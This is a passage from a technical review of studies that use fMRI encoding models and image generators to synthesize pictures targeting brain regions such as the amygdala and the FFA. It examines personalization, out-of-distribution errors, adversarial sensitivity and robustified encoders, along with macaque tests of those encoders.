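Seven people took part, but the researchers excluded one who moved too much in the scanner. Each person viewed all 325 images twice, in blocks of 14 images from the same set. The researchers averaged the remaining six people's responses to each image and compared the sets, correcting for the ten possible comparisons.

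| Comparison | Measured amygdala response | p |
|---|---|---|
| High photographs vs. near-zero photographs | Higher | < 0.001 |
| Low photographs vs. near-zero photographs | Lower | 0.002 |
| High synthesized vs. near-zero photographs | Higher | < 0.001 |
| Low synthesized vs. near-zero photographs | Lower, not significantly | 0.088 |
| High synthesized vs. high photographs | No significant difference | 0.870 |
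| Low synthesized vs. low photographs | No significant difference | 0.741 |

The images optimized to raise the amygdala's response did impressively well for such a noisy region. They began as photographs with an unremarkable predicted response, and after optimization they drove the amygdala about as well as the best of 72,000 photographs.

The evidence for lowering the response is weaker. The low sets of photographs and synthesized images did not differ significantly from each other, so the results don't show that photographs can lower the response and synthesized images can't. The synthesized images may well have an effect too small for this experiment to detect.

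A p-value of 0.870 also does not show that the synthesized images and the best photographs are equally good. With 65 images per set and the correction the researchers used, two averages had to differ by almost half the standard deviation of the responses within a set to be significantly different. The test could therefore have missed a modest advantage for either kind of image.

The researchers also stopped each search early, so the synthesized images were slightly less optimized than they could have been. Running each search to the end might have produced a somewhat stronger brain response, or only a higher predicted one.

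The main test compares images after averaging over people, so it is better evidence that the result should generalize to new images shown to these six participants than to new participants. Gu and colleagues' analysis allows for variation between people but treats the images as fixed, so it is weaker evidence about new images. A model with random effects for both images and participants would be better, although with six people any estimate of how much individuals vary will be rough.

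### How much else the amygdala images activated

NeuroVolve also compared the response to high images with the response to near-zero photographs in each of 378 regions across the whole brain, once using high photographs and once using high synthesized images. The two sets of differences were strongly correlated across regions (r = 0.82), and for the low images the correlation was 0.69. These figures are somewhat inflated because both comparisons use the same near-zero photographs as their baseline.

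Sixty-three regions changed significantly with both kinds of high image, always in the same direction, so the amygdala was one of many regions that responded. This isn't surprising, since pictures of emotional faces will affect face areas and many other regions. "Amygdala-targeted" therefore describes what the researchers optimized, not where the effect occurred. The objective contained no penalty for activity elsewhere.

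Responses to high photographs and high synthesized images differed significantly in 78 regions, and responses to the two low sets differed significantly in 84. In both comparisons, synthesized images evoked more activity in V4 and some neighboring areas, which may reflect their bright colors and textures. Photographs evoked more activity in areas that process motion, bodies and social interaction, probably because they showed more whole bodies and people doing things. Two sets of images can therefore drive a target about equally well but affect the rest of the brain quite differently.

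### Why beating average images is the weaker claim

The table below lists the main results. "Average" means photographs or synthesized images with a predicted response near the middle of the range, and "best photographs" means the photographs with the highest predicted response in a large collection.

| Study | Target | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | FFA1, EBA, VWFA1 | 6 | Average images | Higher in all three |
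| Gu and colleagues | FFA1, EBA, VWFA1 | 6 | Best photographs | No significant difference in FFA1 or EBA; photographs higher in VWFA1 |
| Shinkle and Lescroart, own models | V3, LO, FFA, EBA, RSC | 2 | Images for other regions | Higher in four of five regions; 4 of 10 tests significant |
| Shinkle and Lescroart, other people's models | V3, LO, FFA, EBA, RSC | 4 | Images for other regions | Significantly higher in V3, EBA and FFA |
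| Gifford and colleagues, photographs only | V1 and V4, up or down | 6 | Average photographs | 7 of 8 predictions confirmed |
| *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization* | Category-selective regions | 12 | Natural images | Greater category selectivity |
| *Diffusion-based stimulus optimization* | FFA and OFA | 12 | One face area against the other | Activated differentially |
| *NeuroVolve* | Amygdala, up | 6 | Average photographs | Higher |
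| *NeuroVolve* | Amygdala, down | 6 | Average photographs | Lower, not significantly |
| *NeuroVolve* | Amygdala, up | 6 | Best photographs | No significant difference |

A picture only needs to show a face to beat average images in the FFA, so an ordinary snapshot would probably do it. When a synthesized image does, this usefully confirms that the encoder has learned roughly what the region prefers and that the generator can produce it. But the maximal photographs in Gu and colleagues' experiment did too, and choosing them required no gradients or image generator. Beating average images is therefore no evidence that synthesis adds anything to ranking photographs.

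The best photographs are a much tougher standard. Gu and colleagues took the 40 with the highest predicted responses out of 72,000, or the top 0.06 percent. If the predictions followed a bell curve, those 40 would average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A synthesized image has to evoke a stronger response than these photographs in a real brain, where encoder errors that inflated its predicted response don't help. If it only matches them, searching a photo collection would work just as well for getting a strong response in the FFA.

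Synthesized images could evoke stronger responses than the encoder's top 40 photographs and still fall short of the most effective photographs in the collection, because the researchers chose the 40 by predicted response. Suppose the predictions correlate at 0.6 with the region's true responses. If the chosen photographs' predicted responses average 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, their true responses would average only about 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 standard deviations above it. Other photographs would evoke stronger responses, but the encoder would have ranked them too low to be chosen.

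## Must the model be fitted to the person who sees the image?

An image for someone who has not been scanned has to be designed using other people's data. The group-level fMRI results suggest this can work, since images made or chosen with models of some people activated the intended regions in others. But people respond differently to the same picture, so an image made for the average brain may activate the target region less than one made for the viewer's own brain.

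### How much do responses differ?

For each pair of their six participants, Gu and colleagues correlated the two people's responses to the same images in FFA1, the EBA and VWFA1. The correlations ranged from 0 to 0.35. In most cases, one person's responses across two viewings were more strongly correlated. The images that evoked the strongest responses also differed from person to person, with only a few shared by several people.

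These figures make people look more different than they are, because scanner noise lowers every correlation. Suppose two people's responses correlate at 0.2, and each person's own responses correlate at only 0.4 between a first and second viewing. The standard correction divides 0.2 by √(0.4 × 0.4), which gives an estimated noise-free correlation of 0.5.

*Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) used the cleaner NSD recordings to compare each participant's responses with the average of the other seven participants'. That average predicted a person's responses better than responses from the same person's earlier viewings did, because averaging over seven people removes much of the noise. For the average activity of a region, then, much of what fMRI can detect is common to everyone.

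### A personal model from one scanning session

A full encoding model of one person takes 35 to 40 hours of scanning. The 2022 study describes a shortcut, which is to predict a new person's regional response as a weighted sum of the predictions for people who already have models. With eight NSD models r₁ to r₈, the personal model is

r_new(x) = c + a₁r₁(x) + … + a₈r₈(x)

and only the eight weights and the constant c have to be fitted to the new person. About 300 images are enough, which takes roughly 40 minutes in the scanner. In tests on the NSD participants, using seven models to predict the eighth person, the weighted sum was not significantly less accurate than a model trained on more than 20,000 of that person's own trials.

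A plain average of the other people's models, which needs no data from the new person, was just as accurate, but it makes the same predictions for everyone. To measure how well a model preserves differences between people, the researchers tested whether pairs of people with similar measured responses also had similar predicted responses. The correlation was 0.61 for the full models and 0.34 for the weighted sums, and it is zero or undefined for the plain average. Models trained from scratch on 300 images scored 0.52 but predicted the responses less accurately.

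The gradient of the weighted sum is

∇r_new(x) = a₁∇r₁(x) + … + a₈∇r₈(x)

so a personal model of this kind can only mix the gradients of eight strangers. If someone's FFA responds unusually strongly to a feature that none of the eight models responds to, no choice of weights will reproduce this. And if the eight models rank images similarly, most sensible choices of weights will give much the same ranking as the plain average.

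Still, the weighted sums captured some real differences between people, such as how strongly their face areas respond to animal faces relative to human ones. The researchers used the personal models of six new people to synthesize ten images for each of three face areas, and counted the animals and humans in them. The balance of animals to humans correlated with the measured preference for animal over human faces (r = 0.54 across the 18 combinations of person and area).

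### Personalized images in the scanner

Gu and colleagues then tested whether personalized images drive the brain more strongly. They fitted a weighted sum for each of their six participants, using 384 images from the first session, or about 2 percent of the data behind a full NSD model. The target was FFA1. At a second session, each person viewed 128 images, half of them photographs and half synthesized:

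- 64 chosen or synthesized with the person's own model
- 40 taken at random from the other participants' personalized sets
- 24 group images from the first session

The table gives the difference in measured response for each comparison. A positive number means the set named first evoked the stronger response, and an asterisk marks a difference significant after correction for multiple tests. The areas run from the back of the brain to the front, ending with face areas in the medial and anterior temporal lobe (mTL and aTL).

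| Comparison | OFA | FFA1 (target) | FFA2 | mTL | aTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vs. group, synthesized | −0.016 | −0.002 | 0.076 | 0.214* | 0.122 |
| Own vs. other people's, synthesized | 0.019 | 0.074 | 0.112* | 0.179* | 0.134* |
| Own vs. group, photographs | −0.034 | 0.039 | 0.008 | 0.042 | −0.136* |
| Own vs. other people's, photographs | −0.002 | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.076 | −0.060 |
| Own synthesized vs. own photographs | −0.020 | −0.045 | −0.077* | −0.005 | 0.103* |

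Personalization produced no significant gain in FFA1, the only area it was meant to affect. Compared with the group images, the difference there was practically zero. The gains came in FFA2 and the two areas further forward, where people's own synthesized images beat the ones made for other participants. Personalized photographs had no significant advantage anywhere, and in the aTL area they did worse than the group photographs. (The paper's text places this last result in the mTL area, which does not match its table. The text also counts the aTL gain over group images as significant, although it was so only before correction.)

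The comparison with other people's images is more convincing than the comparison with the group images. An image made for one participant also served as another participant's "other" image, so a few images that evoke strong responses in most people should not bias the result much. There were only 12 group images of each kind, and the participants had already seen them in the first session, so the personalized images' advantage over them could be partly due to novelty.

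Oddly, a model fitted to FFA1 helped everywhere except FFA1 and the OFA. Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains respond more alike to the basic layout of a face, which earlier areas process, than to things like identity, which later areas process. That may be right, but the pattern itself is uncertain. The FFA1 gain over other people's images (0.074) was not much smaller than the significant gain in FFA2 (0.112), and a follow-up test for a steady rise from back to front was not significant (p of about 0.10). With six people, the study could easily have missed a small benefit in FFA1.

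Personalization probably failed with photographs because a personal model can only choose among existing pictures, whereas an optimizer can adjust an image to suit one person. The training images may also have limited the personal models. They were the first session's maximal and average images for three regions, so the models may have learned how much more strongly a person's FFA1 responds to faces than to words, but not which faces it responds to most.

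### Differences that only models have shown

Larger personal models suggest stronger individual differences, but the evidence so far comes only from predicted responses. For each of the eight NSD participants, *NeuroVolve* started from the same 1,000 photographs and optimized them using that person's encoder. It then used the second, CLIP-based encoder to select the best 50 results for each of six regions. In all six regions, the images for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the images for other people. Among the best natural photographs, this difference was significant only in the EBA and a word area.

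The researchers also checked whether two people with similar top photographs got similar synthesized images. The correlation across pairs of people was 0.80 in the FFA, 0.62 in the EBA and 0.40 for all six regions together. There was no significant relationship in the PPA, the word area or hV4. For two participants, both the FFA photographs and the synthesized images featured young children, while another participant's mostly showed groups of adults.

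All of these similarities depend on encoders, because the researchers used them to select the photographs as well as the synthesized images. When the researchers ranked the photographs by measured response instead, the relationship was still significant in the FFA but not in V1 or across regions. Nobody scanned the eight people looking at their personalized images. The encoders' training photographs also differed from person to person, which may explain some of the apparent differences between brains.

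Similar model-based evidence suggests that images carry over from one person to another. In *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) edited 50 photographs to raise or lower the predicted FFA or PPA response of one NSD participant. A second participant's predicted responses moved in the same direction. The researchers call this relatively unsurprising, because the two people's FFA readouts are correlated. They also tried a harder task, which was to raise the predicted PPA response while lowering that of the RSC, another scene area with very similar preferences. This also transferred on average, but the effect was small.

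### Encoders that adapt from a few examples

A weighted sum predicts one number per region. Targeting arbitrary voxels requires a separate readout for each, which normally takes thousands of images per person. *Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) presents a faster method, BraInCoRL. It uses in-context learning, a technique from language models, which can learn a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights.

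BraInCoRL takes a list of images with one voxel's response to each and outputs linear readout weights for that voxel. The developers trained the network first on simulated voxels and then on real voxels from three NSD participants. For a fourth person, they supplied 100 images with that person's responses and ran the network once per voxel, with no further training. The table shows the share of variance explained in two people tested this way.

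| Model | Images from the new person | Face voxels | Average over five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 9,000 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.19 |
| BraInCoRL | 100 | 0.16, 0.13 | 0.13, 0.15 |
| Ridge regression | 300 | 0.13, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.12 |
| Ridge regression | 100 | 0.10, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.08 |
| Other people's responses, matched by anatomy | 0 | 0.13, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.06 |

BraInCoRL used about a ninetieth of the data and explained more than 80 percent as much variance in face voxels as the fully trained model. The anatomical average was much worse overall, though it did better than BraInCoRL for food voxels in both people. BraInCoRL also outperformed ridge regression on BOLD5000, a dataset from a different scanner with different people and pictures. A random set of 100 images worked better than 100 images chosen to suit a region's preferred category, which supports the suspicion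 that Gu and colleagues' training images were too narrow.

A follow-up system, BrainCoDec, uses these inferred readouts to identify what a new person is looking at. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) reports that, with 200 example images, the system picked the right picture out of 907 on the first guess 22.7 percent of the time and placed it in the top five 54.0 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 and 0.6 percent by chance. This is decoding rather than synthesis, but it shows that the readouts contain a good deal of information about the individual.

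BraInCoRL's readouts are linear and take their input from a standard vision network, so a method such as BrainDiVE could use them to get gradients for a new person after a short scan. Neither paper reports a scanner test of images made this way.

### What an average model can and cannot reach

An average model predicts a region's overall response well but predicts the pattern of activity across its voxels poorly. Zou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *SENSA*, measured pattern prediction in NSD by subtracting each voxel's average response and then correlating the predicted and measured patterns for each image. A model trained on other people and mapped onto a new person's anatomy reached a correlation of 0.046. With 400 images and the new person's responses to them, it reached 0.300, close to the 0.348 for a model trained on that person's full data. When the researchers shuffled which response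 went with which image, the correlation fell to 0.0005, so the gain depended on learning how that person responds to particular images.

This fits with the success of the plain average in the 2022 study. Two people's FFAs can have the same average response to a face even if the voxels with particular preferences lie in different places. On present evidence, an average model is therefore nearly as good as a fitted one for raising a stranger's overall FFA response, but producing a chosen pattern within the FFA would probably require recordings from that person.

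The same limit applies to TRIBE v2, a much larger model. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that, without retraining, it predicted a new group's average response to films and speech better than most members' own recordings did. They still had to fine-tune it on up to an hour of each person's data to predict individuals better.

Even a good personal encoder may not capture how a person's perception differs from other people's. Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, used a task in which the eight NSD participants arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. The personal encoders reproduced the differences between people's brain responses well (a correlation of 0.82). But people whose encoders were alike did not tend to judge the photographs alike (−0.03), nor did people whose measured brain responses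 were alike (−0.19). Eight people are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

Chong and colleagues then adjusted each encoder using the person's own judgments and tested it on photographs not used in the adjustment. The correlation with differences in judgment rose to 0.51, while the encoders lost about 9 percent of their accuracy in predicting voxel responses. For these eight people, 45 minutes of sorting photographs provided more information about how individuals differ in perceived similarity than 30 to 40 scanning sessions did.

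## When do the surrogate's predictions and gradients go wrong?

An encoding model's accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to how accurate its gradient is. Photographs hardly vary in some directions of image space, so testing on them won't reveal the model's errors in those directions. An optimizer will probably find these errors because it can change an image in any direction that raises the prediction.

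A toy example shows how bad this can get. Suppose an image has only two properties: a, the amount of face-like content, and b, the strength of some faint pixel pattern. The real brain region responds only to a, but the encoding model predicts

r = a + 50b

Across photographs, a has a standard deviation of 1, and b varies independently with a standard deviation of only 0.002. The 50b term therefore adds little to the predictions, which correlate with the true responses at 0.995. But the gradient of r is (1, 50), which points almost entirely toward the faint pattern. A step of length 0.1 along the gradient raises the predicted response by 5, or about five standard deviations, but raises the true response by only 0.002.

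No real encoder is this accurate, and with a real image the model can be wrong in far more than two directions. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* similarly points out that, for brain models in general, two encoders with the same accuracy on held-out data can still imply different preferred images for the same region.

### Images unlike the training photographs

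The eight NSD participants viewed 284 artificial images in one more scanning session. Gifford and colleagues released the recordings as NSD-synthetic. The images include 112 spiral gratings, 64 patches of colored noise and 40 single words, as well as scenes turned upside down, reduced to line drawings or faded to low contrast.

Gifford and colleagues trained encoding models on the original photographs and tested them on both photographs and artificial images. Even after they corrected for noise, the models were clearly less accurate on the artificial images, in both early and higher visual areas. Part of the gap arose because the test photographs came from the same scanning sessions as the training data. When the training and test photographs came from separate sessions, the score for photographs fell by about 6.5 percentage points and the score for artificial images was almost unchanged,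 but a gap remained.

The size of the drop depended on the type of image. Encoders built on a vision transformer explained about 40 percent of the predictable variance for the manipulated scenes, roughly as much as for ordinary photographs, but only 13 percent for the spiral gratings. To measure how unusual each type was, the researchers mapped all the brain responses in two dimensions, with similar responses close together, and calculated each type's average distance from the training photographs. Accuracy tended to fall as distance rose (a rank correlation of −0.36). The encoders also became worse at identifying which image had evoked a given response.

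Real photographs can be out of distribution too. When Gifford and colleagues held out the NSD photographs with the most unusual responses, prediction accuracy on them was between the scores for typical photographs and for artificial images.

Calculating distance on this map requires brain responses, which someone designing a new image does not have. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studied a substitute that needs only the images. It used electrode recordings from seven macaques that viewed 8,233 different photographs. The recordings came from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the highest stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway. The distance between images in the feature space of an object-recognition network strongly predicted how well the encoding models would generalize. An experimenter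 could use this distance to flag synthesized images whose predicted responses are least trustworthy before scanning anyone.

NSD-synthetic tests region-targeted images only indirectly. Nobody optimized its 284 images against an encoder, so the results show how models extrapolate but not how an optimizer would exploit their errors. Most of the images are also too simple to activate higher visual areas strongly. Gifford and colleagues say that conclusions from the dataset may be most robust for early visual areas, so it is better evidence about V1 than about the FFA.

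### Models that look equally good on photographs

The gap in accuracy between two encoders can also be larger on artificial images than on photographs. On photographs, an encoder built on AlexNet predicted responses better in early visual areas and one built on a vision transformer did better in higher areas, with differences of at most about 10 percentage points of explained variance. On the artificial images, the transformer-based encoder did better in both, by up to 25 points.

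Gifford and colleagues found a similar reversal between two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on labeled images and the other, MoCo, trained without labels. In higher visual areas, the network trained with labels predicted responses to photographs slightly better, but MoCo predicted responses to artificial images better. Madan and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed drastically when the test images differed from the training images.

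Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, compared 70 networks trained on ImageNet. They called a network robust if it handled unusual images better than its accuracy on ordinary images would suggest, which is different from resisting adversarial attacks. In higher visual areas, the more robust networks matched brain responses to synthetic images more closely, but not responses to natural images.

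Even natural images can provide a harder test if researchers leave a whole concept out of the training data. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) trained encoders on one person's data without any animals, then used each encoder's predicted responses to help train a decoder, a model that infers the image from brain activity. Encoders with similar overall accuracy differed widely in how much they helped, and the most useful were those that best predicted responses to the missing concept. This check needs no new scans, so anyone fitting an encoder to an existing dataset can run it.

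Ruolin Wang and colleagues also tested whether the 126 encoders of the FFA, PPA and EBA discussed earlier could reproduce the findings of 20 published experiments. Their framework, Cortex, simulates the experiments on each encoder without refitting it. According to their Vision Sciences Society abstract, an encoder built on CLIP-ResNet50 consistently ranked near the top for prediction but reproduced none of the EBA-specific findings.

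### Predictions ten standard deviations above average

An optimizer that starts from noise can end up far outside the range of photographs. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example. An AI agent wrote the vision part of the encoder as a readable 865-line program, which computes 9,996 features with explicit operations such as edge filters and curvature measures. Only a ridge readout was fitted to data, using 7-tesla recordings of five people from the LAION-fMRI dataset.

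The encoder predicted responses to real photographs reasonably well. Its predictions of a region's average response correlated with the measurements at 0.53 in the FFA and 0.70 in the PPA. The 20 photographs it ranked highest for each region evoked measured responses 1.3 to 1.7 standard deviations above that region's average.

Mehta and colleagues then ran gradient ascent from noise to make one image for the FFA and one for the PPA. The predicted responses were 9.6 standard deviations above average for the FFA image and 10.3 for the PPA image, while the best photograph reached about 2.5. The FFA image shows a skin-toned blob in the center, and the PPA image shows a lattice of horizontal and vertical lines. Nobody viewed either image in a scanner, and the researchers call the predictions extrapolations.

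A real brain region almost certainly can't respond this strongly, because neurons have a maximum firing rate. A linear readout has no such limit. If a feature with a positive weight doubles, its contribution to the prediction doubles too. BrainDiVE's normalized readout has a limit, but it may not match the brain's.

The encoder also made a more obvious mistake. Mehta and colleagues had to fix the contrast of the synthesized images because the optimum was otherwise a blank image, which is clearly not what the FFA or PPA prefers. People can read every feature in this program, so the problem can't come from a hidden quirk of a trained vision network. The readout learned from photographs, none of which was blank or nearly so, and its predictions were wrong when the optimizer reached such images.

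### Changes too small to see

Encoders can also go wrong on images almost identical to a photograph they predict well. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, tested how much tiny pixel changes could alter an encoder's prediction. They fitted ridge readouts from 14 pretrained vision networks to NSD responses in the FFA, PPA and EBA of four people, using 485 photographs for fitting and 515 others for testing. The networks predicted the test responses almost equally well.

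For each voxel i, the researchers defined an encoder's sensitivity as

s_i = max |r_i(x + δ) − r_i(x)|, over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the photograph, r_i is the predicted response and ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the change. Nobody can try every possible δ, so they followed the gradient for a few steps, once to raise the prediction and once to lower it, and kept the larger effect. The true maximum could therefore be higher than the value they report. In total they ran nearly two million attacks.

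Their main perturbation budget was ε = 5. Spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values, this changes each one by about 1.3 percent of its full range. In a pilot experiment, people could not detect noise of this size.

A barely visible change to a face photograph pushed the FFA response predicted by an encoder built on CLIP ResNet-50 well outside its normal range. All the standard encoders were already highly sensitive at ε = 1, though some, such as the one built on BLIP2, were more stable.

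When the researchers shuffled the perturbation, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern, it had almost no effect. Some simple mathematics explains why. For a small change, the largest possible effect on the prediction is about ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient. A random change of the same size has a typical effect of only

ε‖g‖/√150,528 ≈ ε‖g‖/388

because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction in a space with so many dimensions. An encoder can therefore seem perfectly stable under camera noise and still be easy to attack.

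Encoders differ much more in sensitivity than in accuracy, so McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that sensitivity is a better way to tell them apart. But a large spread doesn't show which encoder is closest to the brain. A model that predicted the same response to every image would have zero sensitivity and be useless. The argument also holds only if the brain barely reacts to invisible changes, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how targeted noise affects voxel responses.

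### Do different encoders have similar gradients?

If several encoders had learned what drives the FFA, the same small change to an image should affect all of them. McNeal and Ratan Murty tested this with a transfer matrix. For each encoder, they perturbed a photograph with one gradient step of size ε = 5, targeting the average response of 50 well-predicted voxels, and then ran the perturbed photograph through every other encoder. The matrix's columns correspond to the encoders that produced the perturbations and its rows to the encoders that received them.

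The diagonal entries, where an encoder received its own perturbation, were large. For standard encoders, nearly all the other entries were small. To a first approximation, a perturbation from encoder i changes the prediction of encoder j by

ε‖g_j‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two encoders' gradients. Weak transfer therefore means that the gradients are close to perpendicular.

Comparing single gradients could be misleading, since two encoders might be sensitive to the same few directions but differ in which one matters most. The researchers therefore also compared whole sets of directions. For each encoder they calculated the Jacobian, a matrix whose 50 rows are the gradients of the 50 voxels. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then gives the 50 directions in pixel space that change these predictions the most. Together the directions span what the researchers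 call the encoder's perturbation subspace. They compared the subspaces of each pair of encoders using three measures, all of which run from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical):

- the cosine of the angle between the two most sensitive directions
- the share of one encoder's most sensitive direction that lies inside the other's subspace
- the average cosine of the principal angles, which measures how much the two subspaces overlap as a whole

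For standard encoders, the first measure was near zero and the other two were low, so encoders that made very similar predictions for photographs had almost unrelated gradients.

Even without a scan, the differences between encoders' gradients strongly suggest that most standard encoders have a gradient very different from the brain's. Suppose ten encoders have gradients that are all perpendicular to one another. Whatever the direction of the real FFA's gradient, the squares of its cosines with the ten others can add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.1. A perturbation from a typical one of these encoders would then have at most about √0.1, or 32 percent, of the effect on the FFA that the best perturbation of the same size would have. With more encoders, the limit would be even lower. The encoders' real gradients are not exactly perpendicular, but it is hard to see how most of them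 could be close to the brain's.

The small training set may have somewhat exaggerated the disagreement. Readouts fitted to 485 photographs have noisier weights than those fitted to the usual 9,000 or so, and this noise would make the gradients differ more. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because encoders built on robustified networks were fitted to equally few photographs and agreed better.

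### Robustified encoders

At each step in training a robustified network, an algorithm looks for the small image change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to give the right label anyway. In symbols, training minimizes the average over images of

max loss(x + δ, correct label), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Changing an image imperceptibly can reverse some of the features that ordinary vision networks rely on. These features are little help during adversarial training, so the network learns to use others. An encoder built on an adversarially trained network has the usual readout, so any improvement comes from the vision network's part of the gradient.

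McNeal and Ratan Murty used publicly available robustified versions of ResNet-50. These predicted brain responses about as well as the standard networks but were much less sensitive to perturbations, and their perturbation subspaces overlapped more. Perturbations from standard encoders hardly transferred to the robustified ones, while perturbations from robustified encoders transferred somewhat better to the others.

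At ε = 5, however, the robustified encoders' perturbations were too weak to change even their own predictions much. The researchers therefore fixed the effect instead of the budget, and increased ε until each encoder's own prediction had changed by about 1. Robustified encoders needed much larger perturbations to get there. These transferred reliably to other encoders, especially other robustified ones, and they changed the photographs in ways that make sense:

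| Target | Effect on the photograph |
|---|---|
| FFA, up or down | Faces become more or less face-like |
| PPA, up | People turn into parts of the background |
| PPA, down | Parts of the scene blur or vanish |
| EBA, up or down | Body parts stand out more or disappear |

Standard encoders reached the same predicted effect with a much smaller ε, and their perturbed photographs looked unchanged.

The evidence for robustified encoders is limited in two ways. The robustified encoders all shared one architecture, which could explain some of their agreement, while the standard encoders had many. The second transfer test also used larger perturbations for the robustified encoders than for the standard ones. Random noise of the same size had less effect, but it is a weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to every gradient. Enlarging the standard encoders' perturbations to the same size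 would be a fairer control.

McNeal and Ratan Murty did not measure brain responses to the perturbed images, which they present as predictions for future experiments. A perturbation that makes a picture more face-like would plausibly raise the FFA's response. But robustified classifiers trained without brain data can also produce meaningful changes, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such classifiers to alter people's choices. The perturbations therefore probably look meaningful mostly because of robust training, so their appearance doesn't show that the readout captures the FFA's selectivity.

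Some supporting evidence comes from decoding. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate fMRI responses into the features of either standard CLIP or robustified versions of it. With the best robustified version, the model's first guess at which image a person had seen was correct 13 percent more often, in relative terms, than with standard CLIP. The robustified features also matched the similarity structure of the brain responses better when compared directly, without a decoder. This suggests that robust training moves a network's features closer to the brain's. But the participants saw only ordinary photographs, so the study doesn't test whether the gradients are closer too.

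### A test in monkeys

The closest test of such gradients in living brains is *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), which ran six experiments on three macaques with electrodes in the IT cortex. On the first day of each two-day experiment, the monkey viewed 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each, while the researchers recorded from about ten sites, each capturing the activity of several neighboring neurons. Overnight, they fitted a robustified ResNet-50 to the recordings and used it to perturb a new set of photographs. On the second day, they recorded the same sites' responses to the original and perturbed versions.

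The aim was to shift the activity of the sites in a chosen direction and to change nothing else. Let Δ be the list of changes at the n sites, and û the target direction, a list of numbers with length 1. Then

intended shift = Δ · û

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · û)û‖ / √(n − 1)

The intended shift and the side effect are both measured in σ, the standard deviation of normal responses to natural images. Dividing by √(n − 1) gives the average size of the side effect per dimension. The optimizer had to maximize the intended shift while keeping the predicted side effect within a limit of 0.1 to 0.5σ.

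In one experiment, each perturbation targeted a single site. Ordinary photographs evoked between 54 and 294 spikes per second at one of these sites, and the perturbed versions evoked an average of 514. Responses at the other sites typically changed very little. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible.

Four more experiments targeted combinations of ten sites, each with ten directions and 50 photographs. Responses shifted by an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction, which is large given that a range of about 4σ covers 95 percent of normal responses. The model had predicted larger shifts and smaller side effects. The measured side effect was about 1.1σ for a single image, at least twice the limit given to the optimizer.

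The 1.1σ figure is an average per dimension. Multiplying it by √9 gives a total unintended shift of about 3.2σ, slightly more than the intended shift but spread over nine other dimensions. The side effects pointed in different directions for different photographs, so averaging across images partly canceled them out.

The model was better at ranking the target directions. Those it predicted would allow a large shift usually did. But in three of the four experiments, the researchers had picked the eight directions with the largest predicted shifts and the two with the smallest, which makes a correlation easier to find. The fourth sampled directions evenly, so it is a better test, and its predicted and measured shifts were also correlated.

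To find out why the model was overconfident, Gaziv and colleagues simulated a monkey whose "neurons" were units of the same vision network. This made the network exactly right by construction, so only the readout had to be learned. Even with a training set as large as ImageNet, the ratio of intended shift to side effect was five times worse than predicted. Errors in the readout alone can therefore spoil much of a perturbation's precision.

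The model also predicted that no fixed perturbation would work on every photograph. When the researchers had the optimizer find a single pattern to add to all the images, the predicted shift fell to about zero. They did not test this prediction in the monkeys. The prediction is expected because a nonlinear model has a different gradient at each image, so a pattern that raises the response to one photograph may lower the response to another. Each perturbation therefore has to be computed for the image the viewer will see.

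In a sixth experiment, the researchers imitated natural viewing by showing sequences of crops from smartphone photographs. Each crop appeared for about 180 milliseconds, roughly as long as the eyes rest on one spot, and had its own perturbation. The shifts were about as large (2.9σ) as in the standard setup (3.2σ).

These experiments weaken one argument against sensitive encoders. If nearly invisible changes to an image can drive neurons in IT cortex beyond their usual range, a good model of those neurons has to be sensitive to such changes too. The trouble with a standard encoder is probably that it reacts to different tiny changes than the brain does, rather than that it reacts to tiny changes at all.

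The results' implications for fMRI surrogates are less clear. Strong effects on individual neurons could cancel out within a voxel. The model was fitted to the same animal the day before, using at least 20,000 recorded responses per experiment, whereas a surrogate for a new person has no recordings from that person. Every experiment used a robustified network, so the results don't show how much worse a standard one would have done.

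### Why natural-looking images hide a bad gradient

Given how little standard encoders' gradients have in common, it may seem surprising that region-targeted images work in the scanner. The most likely reason is that the generator throws away most of the gradient. Let K be the matrix that gives how fast each pixel changes with each number in the generator's code. A gradient step of size η on the code changes the image by approximately

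Δx = η K Kᵀ ∇r

Multiplying ∇r by Kᵀ removes any part of it that is perpendicular to every change the generator can make. A generator trained on photographs can't easily produce faint, precisely arranged noise, so this removes most of the part of the gradient that would add such noise.

In the toy example from the start of this section, suppose a generator keeps b within four standard deviations (0.008) of its average. The faint pattern can then add at most 50 × 0.008 = 0.4 to the prediction. To raise the prediction further, the optimizer has to increase a by adding face-like content. The encoder still has the same error, but the finished image looks right and would activate the target region in a real brain.

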